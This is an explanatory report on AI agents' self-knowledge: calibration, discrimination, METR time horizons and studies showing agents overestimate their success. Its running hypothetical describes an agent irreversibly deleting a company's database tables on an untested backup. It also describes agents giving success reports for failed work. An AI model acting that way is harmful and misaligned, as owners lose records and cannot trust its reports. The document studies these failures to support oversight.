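# AI agents that plan well but know their own limits poorly: what this means for safety

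## How an AI agent can plan well and still misjudge itself

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. Agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they often misjudge whether they will succeed, what they have already done, and what situation they are working in. Researchers study these judgements as self-knowledge or metacognition. Errors in them matter for safety because people increasingly let agents act without checking each step.

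An agent can plan a task well and still be wrong about what it can do. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. The agent takes 40 steps, and an engineer watching would approve of nearly all of them. It reads the layout of the old tables, writes a conversion script, tests the script on a thousand records, finds that it garbles the dates, and fixes it. In step 6 it makes a backup. In step 31 it deletes the old tables because the new ones need the disk space, and notes that it can restore the backup if anything goes wrong. But it can't, because the backup tool encrypts its files with a key that the agent's account isn't allowed to read. The agent never tried a restore, so it didn't discover this before deleting the tables.

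### Agent, planning and self-knowledge

In the textbook definition from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), agents perform actions, observe the effects, and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work, and repeats the loop until the task ends.

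The harness matters for self-knowledge because many of an agent's limits come from it rather than from the model. The same model could have restored the backup under a different account. It could not have learned in training which account it would get that weekend, so the agent had to check its access or try the restore.

Planning means choosing and ordering actions by their expected results, and revising them as results come in. It includes repairing the script after the test on a thousand records as well as writing the first list of steps. Self-knowledge means having accurate beliefs about one's own abilities, knowledge, past actions, situation or internal states. Here, an agent counts as believing something if it states it or acts in a way that makes sense only if it is true. Deleting the old tables showed the agent's belief in the backup at least as clearly as writing the note did.

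### Five things an agent can be wrong about

The word "self-knowledge" covers beliefs about quite different objects, and an agent can be right about one and wrong about the next.

| Object of the belief | The agent's question | An example from the migration | What an observer can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Will I succeed? | The agent expects a restore to work | The result of an attempt |
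| Knowledge | Is my answer right? | It states that the new database stores every date in universal time | The database's documentation |
| Conduct | What did I do? | It reports that it verified the backup, when it only listed the file | The log of its commands |
| Situation and permission | Where am I, and what may I do? | It takes the live server for a test copy | The harness's settings and the owner's instructions |
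| Internal states | What is going on inside me? | It says that it is unsure about the script | Measurements of the model's internal activity |

The last column shows why researchers need different experiments for each row. A belief about ability concerns the future, so the agent can only forecast or run a small trial. A belief about conduct concerns past actions that the harness has already recorded, often in the text the model is reading as it writes its report. Internal states are the hardest to check. A model could produce a believable "I am unsure" by reading its own hesitant sentences, as any outsider could, without any access to the state that made them hesitant. That would not be introspection, which requires the state itself to cause the report.

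Real errors often involve more than one row. In the migration, the agent wrongly forecast that the restore would work (an error about ability) because it wrongly believed that the account could read the key (an error about permission). Training the agent to lower all its forecasts would not have corrected its belief about the key, but running one command to list its access rights would have.

### Monitoring and control

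In 1979 the psychologist John Flavell wrote about metacognition, people's knowledge and monitoring of their own thinking. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described it in 1990 as an interaction between two levels. At the object level, a person does a task, such as learning a list of foreign words. At the meta level, the person tracks how the learning is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level ("I don't know this word yet"), and control carries decisions back ("study it again").

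Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) apply this pair of processes to AI systems in a position paper, *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. In their account, the system produces intermediate material, such as a line of reasoning or a piece of retrieved evidence, and interprets it as a signal about how the work is going. A control policy then turns the signal into an action, and in stronger cases the system carries the consequences into its later behaviour.

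In the migration, the material is the output of the backup tool, which shows a large file with the right name. The signal is the agent's estimate that a restore would work. The policy might be a rule to delete the old tables only when that estimate is above 95%, and to run a trial restore otherwise, and the action is the deletion.

The agent can fail in two ways. It may assume the backup works because a file exists, which is a failure of monitoring. Or it may write that it doubts the backup and then delete the tables anyway, which is a failure of control. The same records are lost either way, but better estimates would fix only the failure of monitoring. Ji and colleagues count monitoring as metacognitive only when the system can use the result to evaluate or control what it does.

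Some evidence suggests that the problem usually lies in how agents estimate their own abilities (monitoring) rather than in how they act on those estimates (control). In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let language models choose whether to take on tasks where failure carried a penalty. On these tasks, every model overestimated its chances of success but made approximately rational decisions given its own estimates.

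Ji and colleagues use "metacognition" for a functional capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity. They expressly separate it from subjective awareness, so none of this implies anything about consciousness. An autopilot that detects a faulty speed sensor and hands the aircraft back to the pilot has a little of this capacity, but nobody infers that it feels anything. In their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition, and they note that many papers apply the word more loosely, to any model that rereads and revises its answer. Revision alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can rewrite an essay three times without any accurate idea of what it gets wrong.

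### Four combinations of planning and self-knowledge

Psychologists have long treated skill at a task and accurate self-assessment as separate quantities, though in people the two often rise together. Liu and colleagues report that metacognition correlates strongly with academic performance, and that weak students often overestimate themselves and prepare too little. In signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of how people tell one thing from another, a score written d′ ("d-prime") measures how well someone does the task. A companion score, meta-d′, measures how well the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ gives the quality of the self-assessment relative to the skill, and two people with equal skill can differ widely on it.

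The same separation seems possible in language models. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better than older and smaller ones at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, although Claude models did improve. The study dates from 2025, so it provides no direct evidence about the models of late 2026, but it does show that models can get better at tasks without getting better at assessing themselves.

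If planning and self-knowledge can each be strong or weak, four kinds of agent result, and they would behave differently on the same migration.

An agent that plans well and knows its own limits well treats "I can restore the backup" as an untested claim. Before step 31, it tries a restore on a spare server, finds that the key is missing, and asks the owner for access. Over many tasks, such an agent finishes most of what it starts and asks for help mainly with things it cannot do.

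The agent in the example combines strong planning with weak self-knowledge. Its runs are long and orderly. When it fails, it tends to do so after much correct work, and its final report may read just like the report of a successful run.

An agent with weak planning and strong self-knowledge gets stuck early. It cannot order the tables so that each record points only to records that already exist, and by step 5 it hands the job back with an accurate note explaining why it got stuck. It completes few jobs and takes up a lot of its owner's time, but it does little damage.

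When the agent is weak at both planning and knowing its own limits, it loads the tables in the wrong order, the script crashes, and the agent reports that the migration is complete. This happens often enough, and early enough in each run, that the owner learns within a day to check everything.

The second agent's error lay in an estimate about itself, more than in its planning, even though any competent engineer would have tested the backup before relying on it. Suppose that a trial restore takes two hours, and that losing the records would set the work back by 1,000 hours. The agent puts the chance of needing the backup at 5%, and the chance that a restore would then fail at 2%. The expected loss from skipping the trial is 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000, or one hour. That is less than the two hours the trial takes, so a planner who weighs the two correctly skips it. In fact the restore is certain to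 fail, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 1 × 1,000, or 50 hours. Given the right probability, the same planner would have run the trial.

The objection is partly right. An agent can't carry out 40 steps in a sensible order without some idea of which ones it has done, so long plans require at least some knowledge of its own conduct. But it can keep working even when that knowledge is patchy. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which control a body in a physical or simulated space. Their judgements of current progress became less accurate in the later stages of a task, when some requirements were met, others were not, and earlier successes might have been reversed. At the end, the models still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

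### How far planning has come

The most widely used measure of how long a task agents can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task that the model should complete half the time, where "length" means the time that a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. In simplified form the curve is

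p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, p(t) the predicted chance of success, β the steepness of the decline, and h the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

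When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models was doubling about every seven months. The doubling time has since fallen to four months, an eightfold increase in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore matters because it adds new tasks, some of which would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

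The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

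Progress is also slower where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

A time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent can tell its successes from its failures. METR describes an agent running GPT-5 with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with excellent self-knowledge could therefore have predicted the outcome on about two thirds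 of these tasks before it began. Actual agents can fall far short of that even after they finish. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini reviewed its completed work and predicted a success rate of 77%, when the true rate was 22%.

Agents may become more dangerous if their plans grow longer and more effective while their knowledge of their own limits stays poor. If so, developers need to know whether they can measure that knowledge well enough to decide what to let an agent do alone.

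## Calibration, discrimination and the decision to act

To measure what an agent knows about its own abilities, researchers ask it to estimate the probability that it will complete each of many tasks. They then compare these success forecasts with the results. The forecasts may be too high or too low overall. They may also fail to separate the tasks the agent will complete from those it won't. An agent can have either fault without the other.

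### Bias and sensitivity

Calibration is agreement between forecasts and frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it for a classifier's predictions. Applied to an agent's tasks, perfect calibration means

P(success | forecast = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A calibrated agent completes 80% of the tasks for which it forecasts a 0.8 probability of success, 30% of those at 0.3, and so on. Overconfidence is the amount by which the agent's average forecast exceeds its actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail.

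Psychologists make the same distinction for people. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, separate metacognitive bias, a general tendency to be confident, from metacognitive sensitivity, the counterpart of discrimination. They imagine a woman who gets 60% of the questions right on a general knowledge test. She is 90% confident in each right answer and 80% confident in each wrong one. Her confidence is far too high, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use it to identify every error.

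A single overall rating can't reveal such a pattern. If someone rates their memory at 8 out of 10 and then does badly on a memory test, they may be reluctant to admit a weakness or may really not notice their lapses. Fleming and Lau point out that distinguishing these requires separate ratings for many items. So an agent's statement that it is "usually reliable with databases" is of little use to its owner, but a forecast for each of a hundred database jobs could be very useful.

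### Three agents and ten tasks

Suppose agents A, B and C attempt the same ten tasks and complete the same five. Agent A forecasts a 0.9 probability of success for every task. Agent B forecasts 0.95 for the five it will complete and 0.85 for the five it will fail. Agent C forecasts 0.5 for every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the five successes | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
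| Forecast for the five failures | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Overconfidence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error (ten bins) | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.41 | 0.3625 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of tasks, fᵢ the forecast for task i, and yᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. Agent A misses by 0.1 on five tasks and by 0.9 on the other five, so its score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81)/10, or 0.41.

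Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts the tasks into bins with similar forecasts, takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |success rate in bin m − average forecast in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of tasks in bin m. The result depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, agent B's two forecasts fall into different bins and its ECE is 0.45. With five bins they share one, and the ECE drops to 0.40, although nothing about the agent has changed. Overconfidence is cruder still, because errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent that forecast 0.1 for its five successes and 0.9 for its five failures would have an overconfidence of zero.

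AUROC measures discrimination. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but the quantity has a simple meaning, given as a formula in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026):

AUROC = P(f₊ > f₋) + ½ P(f₊ = f₋)

Here f₊ is the forecast for a randomly chosen success and f₋ the forecast for a randomly chosen failure. The ten tasks contain 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one success and one failure. Agent B gives the success the higher forecast in all 25, so its AUROC is 1. Agents A and C give both tasks the same forecast in every pair. Each tie counts as half, so their AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

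Agent C has the best Brier score of the three, although its forecasts reflect only its overall success rate and nothing about any particular task. Fleming and Lau explain how this can happen using a standard decomposition, in which the Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus resolution. Resolution is larger when tasks with different forecasts have different success rates. The sum is 0.25 + 0.16 − 0 for agent A, 0.25 + 0.3625 − 0.25 for agent B, and 0.25 + 0 − 0 for agent C. Agent B has the highest possible resolution, but its calibration penalty is larger than its resolution, so it scores worse than agent C.

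Unlike the other measures, the Brier score gives an agent an incentive to state exactly what it believes. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states c, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when c equals p. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses it as a training reward for that reason. AUROC gives no such incentive because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. If agent B divided all its forecasts by ten, its AUROC would still be 1.

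### When to attempt a task

Forecasts matter because someone has to decide what the agent should attempt. Let G be the gain if the agent succeeds and L the loss if it fails, and suppose that declining costs nothing. With a success probability of p, the expected value of an attempt is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

p > L/(G + L).

The chance of success an agent needs before it should act depends only on the ratio of the loss from failure to the gain from success. If the two are equal, the threshold is one half. If finishing a database migration unaided would save the agent's owner 10 hours, and failing would lose the owner 1,000, the agent should go ahead only when its chance of success exceeds 1,000/1,010, or about 99%.

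*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. People's choices can also reveal the ratio they have in mind. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

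AI researchers write the payoffs in several equivalent ways. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and "I don't know" earns nothing, which puts the threshold at τ. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme that scores these outcomes +1, −1 and 0, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

Two of the assumptions often fail in practice. Declining usually costs something, because a human then has to do the work. If that cost is K, the threshold falls to (L − K)/(G + L). The rule also assumes that a loss of 100 is exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1. A risk-averse decision-maker would want a higher probability of success before going ahead, and Barkan and colleagues found that all the language models they tested were risk averse, based on the models' choices.

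Suppose that each of the ten tasks pays 1 for success and costs 1 for failure, so that the threshold is 0.5. If the owner uses the forecasts of agents A and B without adjustment, both agents accept all ten tasks, win five, lose five and earn 0. If the owner raises the cut-off to 0.9, agent B accepts only the five tasks that it forecast at 0.95 and earns 5, the maximum possible. No cut-off helps with agent A, because it will always accept either every task or none. Agent C has the same problem and also earns 0.

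Agent C's calibration still helps when failure is expensive. If each failure costs 4, the threshold rises to 0.8. Agents A and B, acting on their stated confidence, again accept every task and end up at 5 − 20 = −15. Agent C declines every task and loses nothing. An agent that knows only its average success rate can avoid work that loses money on average, but it can't identify the tasks within that work that it would complete successfully.

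Real discrimination falls between agent B's and agent C's, and when discrimination is weak, reducing errors means withholding many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct answers if its AUROC is 0.71, and about 28% if it is 0.85. The share of correct answers lost falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. They found no method that reaches this AUROC on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

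An agent also has to apply the threshold, which is hard for small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to abstain unless their chance of being right exceeded a stated level. At a level of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the level from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Barkan and colleagues tested more capable models, which mostly did act on their own forecasts. When a model can't apply the threshold reliably, ordinary code outside the model can compare its forecast with the threshold.

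### Recalibration

The owner of agent B doesn't have to keep a special cut-off in mind. Recalibration is a correction that turns an agent's raw forecasts into better-calibrated ones, using past tasks with known results. In Platt scaling, the most common version for yes-or-no outcomes, the corrected forecast is

q = σ(az + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where z is the raw forecast written as log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)). The evaluator chooses the numbers a and b that make the past results most probable. The number b shifts all forecasts up or down, and a spreads them out or draws them together. The agent itself stays the same.

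For agent B, a = 5 and b = −11.7 would work well. They turn 0.95 into about 0.95 and 0.85 into about 0.05, which lowers the Brier score from 0.3625 to about 0.002. Agent B now earns 5 with the ordinary threshold of 0.5. For this agent, b is needed as well as a. A simpler method called temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as Platt scaling with b set to zero, can move forecasts towards 0.5 or away from it but never across it, so both of agent B's forecasts would stay above 0.5.

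Agent A gains much less. It gives every task the same forecast, so the correction must give every task the same new forecast too. The best choice is 0.5, and agent A becomes agent C. This holds for recalibration of any kind. The corrected forecast depends only on the raw one, so two tasks that the agent can't tell apart beforehand will look the same afterwards. Platt scaling with a positive a also keeps all forecasts in the same order, which leaves AUROC exactly where it was. (A negative a reverses the order and can rescue an agent whose forecasts are consistently backwards, but such an agent already had the information.)

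A coding agent's forecasts can be well calibrated and still do little to separate its successes from its failures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports that when GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its finished work, its forecasts had an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling reduced that to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the scaling kept the forecasts in the same order. With the corrected forecasts, the agent's owner could estimate very accurately how many of its patches work but would have very little idea which ones.

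Recalibration also depends on past tasks resembling future ones. Guo and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution. Moon tested what happens when the distributions differ, by fitting a correction on one set of trivia questions and applying it to another that included questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the corrected forecasts led to worse decisions than giving the models the option to abstain. An agent that moves from routine bug fixes to database migrations may need a new correction, and its owner may have few past migrations to fit it on.

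### Ways to obtain a forecast

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask for one. This works with any model and any task, but the wording matters. Liu and colleagues report that when researchers ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the replies fall on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative replies. Fewer distinct values mean more ties, which limit AUROC. Researchers can also ask models to rate their own competence. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), these ratings predicted failure at least as well as the models' confidence did.

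A second source is the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An evaluator can average the model's certainty over the text of an answer. In another method, called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of "yes". These numbers vary continuously, so they avoid the clustering, but they require access to the probabilities, which a customer of a commercial model may not have.

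For agents, a more basic weakness of average certainty is that it measures confidence in the next token, not in the outcome of the action. A model can be almost certain which characters come next in a command that deletes a table without any information about whether the backup works. Hathidara compared this certainty with the model's stated confidence in a small model playing text games and shopping on a simulated website. Before any special training, certainty about the next token still predicted success better in all three environments. After the model was trained to forecast its own success, its stated confidence was the better predictor in all three.

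A third option is for the evaluator to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the forecast. Semantic entropy, a refined version, measures how far the answers differ in meaning, and Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for it across 30 combinations of model and task. But ten samples require ten runs, which matters little for a trivia question and a lot for a job that takes a weekend. Some actions also allow only one attempt on the real system. And agreement measures consistency, so it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. For example, the migration agent might well have relied on its backup in all ten runs.

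### Before, during and after the task

A forecast made before a task helps to decide whether to start it. But a model that reasons at length before replying may solve a short task before giving its forecast, so Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning when they asked for advance forecasts on single-step coding tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, the model could read the code beforehand but not change or run it.

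During the task, the agent can use what it has seen so far to decide whether to carry on. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies the same comparison as before at each point in a model's reasoning, so the model stops when the expected value of continuing falls below the value of stopping. Time already spent is irrelevant, but the loss from a failure can change sharply from one step to the next. In the migration, stopping at step 30 would have meant losing a few hours. After step 31 the old tables were gone, so a forecast just before that step was more useful than any number of later ones.

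Forecasts made during a task are also easy to misjudge. Hathidara built a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output. It reached an AUROC of about 0.8 or more in all three environments, and in two of them it matched or beat the trained model's stated confidence. Failed attempts presumably last longer, so most late steps belong to them, and an agent whose confidence only declined with time would seem to foresee its failures. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same step removes this effect.

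Once the task is finished, the forecast helps to decide whether a person should check the result. The agent has the most evidence by then, including its own tests. But it is judging work that it made to look right, so the extra evidence may not improve the forecast.

### How the choice of tasks changes AUROC

An agent's AUROC depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. If half the tasks are trivial and half are close to impossible, almost any sensible forecast will score well, even from an agent with very little self-knowledge. If all the tasks are about equally hard for it, the same agent may score near 0.5.

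*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two real coding tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard task a 10% chance, without looking at the attempts. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.9. Within either task it is exactly 0.5, because every attempt has the same forecast.

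The arithmetic follows from a formula in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between tasks)

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. Here there are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, and 18 of them are within a task. The predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.9. In larger datasets λ almost vanishes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models, so the published figures say almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one. The same gap appears in plain question answering. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure of token-level certainty had an AUROC of 0.80 when it compared answers to different questions and 0.58 when it compared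 answers to the same one.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. An owner deciding which jobs to give an agent can use a predictor that only recognises hard tasks, but stopping a bad attempt halfway requires one that reliably distinguishes failing from successful attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping attempts early saves compute only when the AUROC within tasks reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early-warning methods they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

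Comparisons between agents need the same care, because AUROC also varies with how good an agent is at the tasks. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was designed to remove that influence, and Liu and colleagues cite a study in which the ratio and AUROC ranked a group of models in exactly opposite orders. But the ratio works best for questions with a fixed set of answers, and researchers have not yet extended it convincingly to open-ended work. Most studies of agents therefore report AUROC, and their figures are comparable only when the agents attempted the same tasks.

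## How well agents predict their own success

The most detailed evidence on how well agents predict their own success comes from two studies of coding tasks, one by Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) and the other *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026). In both, models predicted far more success than they achieved, and their predictions only modestly distinguished the tasks they completed from the ones they failed. During a task, many models in the first study grew more confident, while average confidence fell for all three models in the second. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and researchers have repeated only some of the measurements.

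### Forecasts before a short coding task

Barkan and colleagues began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short programming tasks in Python. A model read each task and stated, as a percentage, its chance of solving it in one attempt. The researchers warned the model that it might have to do the task later and that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, but they didn't tell it to avoid overconfidence. The model wrote the code in a separate session.

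Every tested model in the three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were still better than chance at telling which tasks they would succeed at, as measured by AUROC. Overconfidence fell with each more capable Claude model, and AUROC seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. But Claude's AUROC started low, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

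The models could reply only with a number and had no hidden reasoning, so these were snap judgements. The results show what a model can tell from reading a task, which is less than an agent could learn by spending ten minutes looking around.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment tested whether models learn from their failures and whether their choices follow from their forecasts. Each model played a software contractor and received nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each contract, it stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see all earlier contracts, solutions and results. *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?*, a companion post, explains that this setting is of interest because a model that knows its abilities may be better at acquiring resources.

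Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that all had failed, adjusting the sets slightly for two models released later. Nine contracts, each solvable or not, allow 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and every model worked through all of them. Across these sequences, exactly half of the contracts at each position were solvable, whatever had come before. A model could learn from its record that it often fails, and perhaps which kinds of task it fails, but not whether the next task would be solvable.

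The task selection probably made the models look better at discrimination than they would on ordinary work, because it left out 676 tasks that some models had solved and others had not. The outcomes of those tasks are presumably the hardest to predict.

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. In general,

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

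A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 earned about zero throughout. Its acceptance rate and forecasts barely changed over the nine contracts, despite instructions to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, as a model with perfect foresight would, and its profits rose.

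Sonnet 3.5 raised its profits by becoming more selective, while its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, measured by AUROC, stayed flat. For example, a model with an AUROC of about 0.71 would earn between five and six cents per contract if it accepted 96% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones. With the same AUROC, it would earn 15 cents per contract if it accepted 65% and 35%. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also raised their profits greatly, mostly in this way. General capability didn't guarantee the improvement, as Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected its forecasts. After failing half of the tasks in their record, all of them still forecast a success rate above 50%.

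Barkan and colleagues checked whether the choices followed from the forecasts by looking for a forecast cut-off that separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. They used a separate cut-off for each level of accumulated profit, since a model that is losing money might reasonably choose differently. The cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions.

The cut-offs also show how a model weighs gains against losses. At the cut-off p, a rational agent with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

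p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u is the value the agent puts on each level of wealth. Set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and suppose that a model with no profit so far accepts only above 75%. Then 0.75 + 0.25 × u(−1) = 0, which makes u(−1) equal to −3. Losing the first dollar is three times as bad for this model as winning one is good. By this calculation every model was risk averse at every level of wealth.

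A model would also demand a stated forecast of 75% before accepting an even bet if its forecasts ran high and its choices somehow allowed for that. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its forecasts did. This could mean that it strongly disliked losses, or that its decisions reflected its record of failure better than its forecasts did. The experiment can't separate these explanations. An owner who wants to know what an agent expects may therefore learn something from offering it a bet as well as asking for a forecast.

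### Forecasts after every tool call

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues that an agent resolves by editing the project's code. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls and, after each one, stated the probability that it would succeed. It gave a final estimate after submitting its work. Barkan and colleagues told the agents that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than success. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, two of each with reasoning switched on.

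For most models, forecasts did not improve as the agents got to know the problem, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call in only four of the ten configurations, all of which used OpenAI models.

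The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps, when their forecasts were most useful, and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which separated the two groups. But it kept rising on the tasks they would fail, until confidence was similar in both groups again. Several of these models improved markedly when they reflected on the submitted work.

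The configurations that could reason before replying were no better than the others, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and discrimination. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning to help, because training a model to reason should also train it to notice when it is going wrong.

### A second copy of the model as judge

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which a solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. A separate copy of the same model made the forecasts, and it could read files but not change them or run tests. It saw the task and the code before the attempt, the record so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and the finished patch afterwards.

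| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| At 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| At 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, when asked to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
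| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the attempt, when asked to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The forecasts mostly erred by overestimating success. Across all models and methods, the judge forecast at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the attempts that failed, but a chance below 30% for only 11% of those that succeeded. Agreement between models was also a poor sign of accuracy. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

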